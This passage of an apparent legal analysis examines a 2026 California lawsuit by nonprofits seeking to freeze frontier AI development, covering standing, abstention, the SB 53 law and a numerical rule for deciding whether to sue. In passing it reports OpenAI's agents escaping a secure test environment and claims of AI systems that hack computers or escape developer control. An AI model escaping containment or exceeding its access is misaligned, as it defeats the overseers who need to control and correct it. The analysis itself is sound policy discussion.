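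State governments have asked for orders that also limit what OpenAI can build. Claims Journal reported a request by eight states, and *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported one by Florida.

| Who is suing | Order sought | What a judge would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits, against five developers | No systems more capable than those of 12 November 2026, and no AI that does AI research autonomously | Whether a new model is more capable, and how much of the research people directed |
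| Eight states, against OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values | Whether a model has the right values, which nobody can yet test reliably |
| Florida, against OpenAI | No new models without independent guardrails | Whether an independent body is checking the models |

Florida's request is the easiest for a judge to handle because OpenAI could satisfy it by bringing in an outside overseer, and the judge would not have to assess the models. The nonprofits may want something similar. In a message that Sommer (2026) reposted, Public Citizen says the companies should pause until enforceable safety standards exist. If the nonprofits asked for an order that ends when an outside body has approved specified tests, their case would look less like *Juliana*, where judges did not want to spend decades supervising energy policy.

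An order might not cover all the work, either. California's supreme court held in 2011 that the Unfair Competition Law did not apply to overtime that employees from other states had worked outside California. SpaceX trains models in Tennessee and much of Google DeepMind is in London, so both companies can argue that this law gives a San Francisco judge no power over their work there. Developers in China would be free to continue, as would any American company the nonprofits did not sue.

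### Replies and reactions

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. The defendants normally have thirty days from receiving the complaint to answer it, and lawyers often agree to extend that. A judge is therefore unlikely to decide anything important before 2027 unless the plaintiffs ask for an urgent order. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling as of the day after the filing.

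OpenAI's reply to Florida suggests what the companies may say. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with states on rules for the entire industry, "not just one company". The nonprofits have partly answered that complaint by suing five developers at once.

Platkin called it "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows are unsafe in any respect. That overstates the law, because companies lawfully sell kitchen knives, cars and chemotherapy drugs. A court asks whether a product is more dangerous than it needs to be, and whether the company warned people. Even before the nonprofits filed, lawyers had urged caution about cases like theirs in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*

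Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs have strong evidence that advanced AI is hard to control but a much weaker case for this injunction. He objects that they treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. Nobody can completely predict how aircraft or medicines will behave, he points out, but society allows them because it can test and monitor them. This is a fair criticism, though airlines and drug companies need a regulator's approval before they sell anything, and AI developers do not. The comparison seems to support compulsory testing more than either a freeze or the present arrangements.

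Published safety research will probably help both sides, since METR judged in its October review that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low but that the company's evidence was inadequate.

### What the Unfair Competition Law requires

The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the nonprofits rely mainly on the first two categories. A judge decides these claims without a jury, as California's supreme court confirmed in 2020, so Dean Ball's worry about jurors writing AI safety standards does not apply here. The law also lets a judge stop a company that only "proposes" to act unlawfully or unfairly, which helps plaintiffs who fear a future harm.

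**Unlawful practices.** A plaintiff can treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofits call five practices unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. Only the hacking clearly matches an existing crime.

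For most of the rest, the plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. A private person can ordinarily sue over a public nuisance only if they suffered a special injury, different from everybody else's. The nonprofits are trying to avoid that requirement by making the nuisance part of an unfair competition claim. A judge may think this gets around a limit the legislature intended.

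**Unfair practices.** No single test tells a judge what is unfair to the public. California's supreme court defined unfairness between competitors in 1999, but its definition does not fit consumer cases, and the appeals courts have since used three different tests:

- The judge weighs the harm that the practice does against its usefulness. Here that would mean deciding whether frontier AI is worth the risk, which few judges would want to do.
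- The plaintiff must point to a policy that legislators have already written into a statute, a regulation or the constitution. The nonprofits could cite SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The plaintiff must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Most possible victims could certainly not avoid an AI disaster, but they have not yet been injured.

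SB 53 could also help the defendants. California's legislators considered this danger in 2025 and chose to make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but did not ban stronger models. Under the 1999 ruling, a company is safe from an unfairness claim only if another law clearly permits the conduct, and SB 53 does not do that. The companies can still argue that the legislature has already decided how to address the danger and that a judge should not override its decision.

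### Who may sue

Until 2004 anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. A few lawyers abused this by threatening hundreds of small businesses, such as car repair shops, over minor paperwork violations and then offering to settle for a few thousand dollars. In November 2004 voters passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have been injured and have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over. Attorneys general and some local prosecutors do not have to meet this condition.

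Advocacy groups gained a clearer way to meet it in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had threatened doctors who referred patients to providers outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours on the problem, advising members and writing to officials. California's supreme court unanimously let the case proceed, because staff time is worth money. A group can sue over such costs if:

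1. it already had a genuine mission before the dispute;
2. the company's conduct threatened that mission;
3. the group spent the money or time responding to the threat, and not on preparing the lawsuit.

The four plaintiffs have drafted their claim of diverted resources to fit the rule on standing. The Associated Press reported that they tie it to the harms that each of the five companies' models threatened. This matters because Meta did not cause the groups to spend hours warning people about ChatGPT. Public Citizen has an old and broad mission, so it probably fits the rule better than the newer or more specialized groups. Normally a claim can proceed if one plaintiff has standing.

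The companies have a good argument against the *Aetna* ruling itself. Proposition 64 was presented to voters as a way to stop suits by people who had not been injured under the US Constitution's standing rules. A year after *Aetna*, the US Supreme Court decided in the mifepristone case that a group cannot create such an injury by spending money on its own advocacy. California's trial and appeals judges must follow *Aetna* unless the California Supreme Court overrules it, so the plaintiffs should be safe on this point for some time. But if the companies lose early rulings on standing, they have good reason to take the question to the California Supreme Court. If the plaintiffs lost there, LASST's hacking suit could also end, because it relies on the same kind of injury.

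### When judges leave policy to legislators

California judges can decline to hear an unfair competition claim, which lawyers call abstention, if they would have to set complicated policy or if supervising the order would take too much of the court's time. In 2001 an appeals court declined to decide whether a health insurer's way of paying doctors was unfair, because that would have drawn it into designing the health-care market. In 2007 another court refused to enforce minimum staffing in nursing homes because a state agency was better able to check each home, even though a statute gave the exact number of hours. But in 2010 an appeals court let a family challenge an insurer's refusal to cover therapy for autism, because the judge mostly had to interpret a statute.

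The hacking claim resembles the autism case because a judge can read the computer crime law and decide whether a company broke it. The capability limit is a much harder case for a court than the 2001 dispute about paying doctors because national security and a large part of the stock market are at stake. If the companies ask the judge to abstain, the most likely result is that the freeze fails early, perhaps on the written filings alone, while a narrower hacking claim survives against OpenAI and Anthropic.

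The companies may also try to get the case dismissed under California's anti-SLAPP law, since so much of the complaint consists of their public statements. This probably won't work, because the nonprofits are suing over what the companies are building, and the state's supreme court held in 2017 that a claim does not arise from speech merely because the plaintiff uses speech as evidence. The nonprofits also seek no damages, which should help them qualify for the law's public-interest exemption.

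### A rule for deciding

A board can put these considerations together with a simple rule. Suing pays if

**chance of winning × value of winning + gains short of winning**

is greater than

**chance of losing × harm from losing + costs + what talks would have yielded.**

This rule considers only the group's side and includes a lawsuit's effects outside court, whereas the settlement range in a private negotiation compares what the two sides would accept.

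For illustration, suppose that a complete win, with the companies obeying both orders, is worth 100 points to the cause, and that the group has a 5% chance of winning. The group expects 3 points from publicity, documents and pressure even if it never wins. Losing would do 4 points of harm through bad precedents or a hostile law. Bringing the case takes resources worth 1 point, and private talks would have yielded 2 points.

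- Suing brings 5% × 100 + 3 = 8 points.
- It costs 95% × 4 + 1 + 2 = 6.8 points.

The suit pays, but only just. If the gains short of winning are 1 point and not 3, suing brings 6 points and still costs 6.8, and the group should stay out of court. The other inputs are almost as sensitive:

| Input | Number used | The suit stops paying if the number is | What a board could base it on |
|---|---|---|---|
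| Chance of winning | 5% | Below about 3.8% | How judges have treated similar claims |
| Value of winning | 100 | Below 76 | A guess |
| Gains short of winning | 3 | Below 1.8 | What other suits have produced, and a guess about this one |
| Harm from losing | 4 | Above about 5.3 | A guess, with the gun cases as a warning |
| Costs | 1 | Above 2.2 | A lawyer's budget |
| What talks would have yielded | 2 | Above 3.2 | Decisions that the developer has changed at the group's request |

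The legal budget is the only number here that anyone could calculate properly, and converting its dollars into points is still a guess. No lawyer can tell a 4% chance from a 6% chance in a case without close precedents. So a board cannot use the rule to decide when the totals are this close. It can use the rule to see which disagreements matter, and whether a director who favors suing has assumed something that the others would reject.

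The value of winning is probably the easiest to overstate. The companies would appeal, and an appeals court could suspend the order during the appeal. Congress could also override it. If these risks make a win worth 40 points instead of 100, suing brings only 5 points and is no longer worthwhile.

Apart from a possible win, the benefits counted should include only what the new suit adds. The states' suits may produce OpenAI's documents anyway. The nonprofits' suit could add more against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which face much less litigation about losing control of their models. Publicity is also a benefit, since the suit came nine days after elections that gave Democrats control of the next Congress.

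The dates of the companies' recent pauses do not fit well with the idea that litigation caused them. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. The first reports that Florida wanted a judge to restrict OpenAI's new models came two days later.

The value of private talks depends on who is suing. Public Citizen and Heat Initiative probably had little private influence to lose, so for them talks may have been worth close to zero. The downside of suing is then 4.8 points, and the case is worthwhile even with gains of 1. For METR, which depends on the companies for access, talks might have been worth 10 points or more, and joining the suit would have been a clear mistake. These groups could agree about AI risk and still be right to make different decisions.

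The remaining problem is that a loss would mostly hurt people who are not plaintiffs. If the harm to everyone else raises the total from 4 points to 8, the downside of suing is 8.6 points even for a group with no talks to lose, and suing is not worthwhile. The damage depends on the judge's reason. A published appeals ruling that staff time is not an injury would hurt LASST's case but not affect state attorneys general. A ruling that judges must leave AI development to legislators could also hurt the attorneys general, including Rob Bonta in his suit against OpenAI.

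The four plaintiffs can limit that harm by agreeing now not to appeal if a trial judge abstains. That is hard to promise in a famous case, and all four would have to keep the promise. They can also argue the hacking claim first, so that the judge has a modest request to grant.

### Will the companies say less?

One objection to the suit is that it punishes honesty, because the plaintiffs are using executives' public warnings about AI against them. If the companies conclude that candor leads to lawsuits, the public and the safety groups will learn less.

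Research on companies and their shareholders gives some support to both sides. Companies seem to disclose less when the law punishes them for what they say, but more when it punishes them for staying silent. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) studied 827 shareholder class actions about what companies had told investors, and found that the companies disclosed less after being sued. Another study found that more high-technology firms published forecasts after Congress gave forecasts some legal protection in 1995. But Douglas Skinner (1994) found that firms announced very bad earnings news early about 25% of the time, compared with less than 10% for other results. He thought they were trying to avoid being sued for hiding it.

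AI developers face some laws of each kind. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable to investors for leaving out a serious risk, so Anthropic's warning about insurance was not really optional. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban does not require an executive to volunteer a probability of disaster in an interview. Silence would not protect a company whose internal messages showed the same fears, as the tobacco companies discovered.

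Still, public statements are useful to a plaintiff before discovery, when it cannot see a company's internal records. A company that writes a long paper on extinction is easier to sue than one that doesn't. Zuckerberg's bland remark was the least useful to the plaintiffs, but they still sued Meta.

Some executives have kept speaking publicly since the suit. Eighteen days after it, Amodei published a long essay on slowing AI development and announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. This is only weak evidence, because he had taken that position before the suit and three weeks is a short time. A better test would be whether the companies' next risk reports are vaguer than their last ones.

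A different lawsuit could do more to discourage talk of slowing down. In September subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI arm and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and so made their subscriptions less valuable (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The subscribers say they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Anthropic is also a defendant in the lawsuit to freeze development. A court order imposed on all five developers would at least not be a private agreement between competitors, but their lawyers would be wary of signing a joint settlement.

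Losing candid interviews would be a minor setback compared with losing voluntary incident reports, because safety groups learn about many failures only when a company looks for them and publishes what it finds. SB 53 requires companies to report the most serious incidents, such as a loss of control that injures somebody, but it probably doesn't cover a false tip to the police. When Anthropic widened its search of test transcripts, it could have found more material for plaintiffs, so its lawyers may advise against the next search.

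For decades, US law has kept federal investigators' aviation accident reports out of damages suits, partly so that airlines and pilots will talk to the investigators. A safety group could support similar protection for AI incident reports and still sue using evidence from victims. Without such a law, a group can rely on victims and public records where it has them, and cite a company's voluntary report only when nothing else proves the incident.

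Under the rule, a loss of candor counts against suing whether the group wins or loses. The illustrative suit comes out ahead by only 1.2 points, so even a modest loss of candor would make it a bad idea.

### A suit over a published promise

A group could also ask for much less, for instance that a developer follow its own published safety framework. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. A developer that breaks its framework can owe a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue for it.

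To seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law without claiming SB 53's penalty, a nonprofit would have to argue that breaking SB 53 is also an unlawful practice. In 2013, California's supreme court let bank customers base a similar claim on a federal law that did not itself give them a right to sue. No court has decided whether SB 53 allows this. The nonprofit could instead call the broken promise a fraud on the public, but a private plaintiff normally has to show that it relied on the promise and lost money as a result. A nonprofit that had always doubted the company would struggle to show that.

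An actual dispute from February 2026 shows another risk. Fortune reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work independently for long periods. A judge can settle a disagreement about wording, so this is a much more ordinary case than the freeze. But OpenAI wrote the framework and can loosen the wording in the next version.

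The rule gives a clearer answer for this kind of suit. All the numbers are again invented, on the same scale:

| | Freeze on five developers | Suit over one published promise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 5% | 30% |
| Value of winning | 100 | 20 |
| Gains short of winning | 3 | 2 |
| Harm from losing | 4 | 1 |
| Costs | 1 | 1 |
| What talks would have yielded | 2 | 2 |
| **What suing brings** | **8** | **8** |
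| **What suing costs** | **6.8** | **3.7** |

On these numbers, the narrower suit brings as much as the freeze suit and has about half the downside, mainly because losing it would do little harm to anybody else. It has one defendant instead of five, but the costs stay at 1 point because a claim about a company's public statements is more exposed to the anti-SLAPP law. Setting the gains short of winning to zero defeated the case for the freeze suit, but the narrower suit still brings 6 points after that change.

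Suing isn't worthwhile if the company can escape the judgment by changing its promise. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days. If that cuts the value of winning from 20 points to 5, suing gains 3.5 points and loses 3.7. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, though no lawsuit had prompted it to. A company that had just lost in court would have a stronger motive. So a group should sue over a promise that would be embarrassing to withdraw or that another law requires the company to keep. A promise to let outsiders test a model before release is a reasonable choice, because customers, regulators and investors would notice if the company withdrew it.

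The group should also consider who would bring the case. An evaluator with access like METR's might lose talks worth 7 points, which would bring the total loss from even this modest suit to 8.7 points, against a gain of 8. The evaluator would do better to give what it can lawfully share to the attorney general, who can collect the penalty and does not need the company's goodwill.
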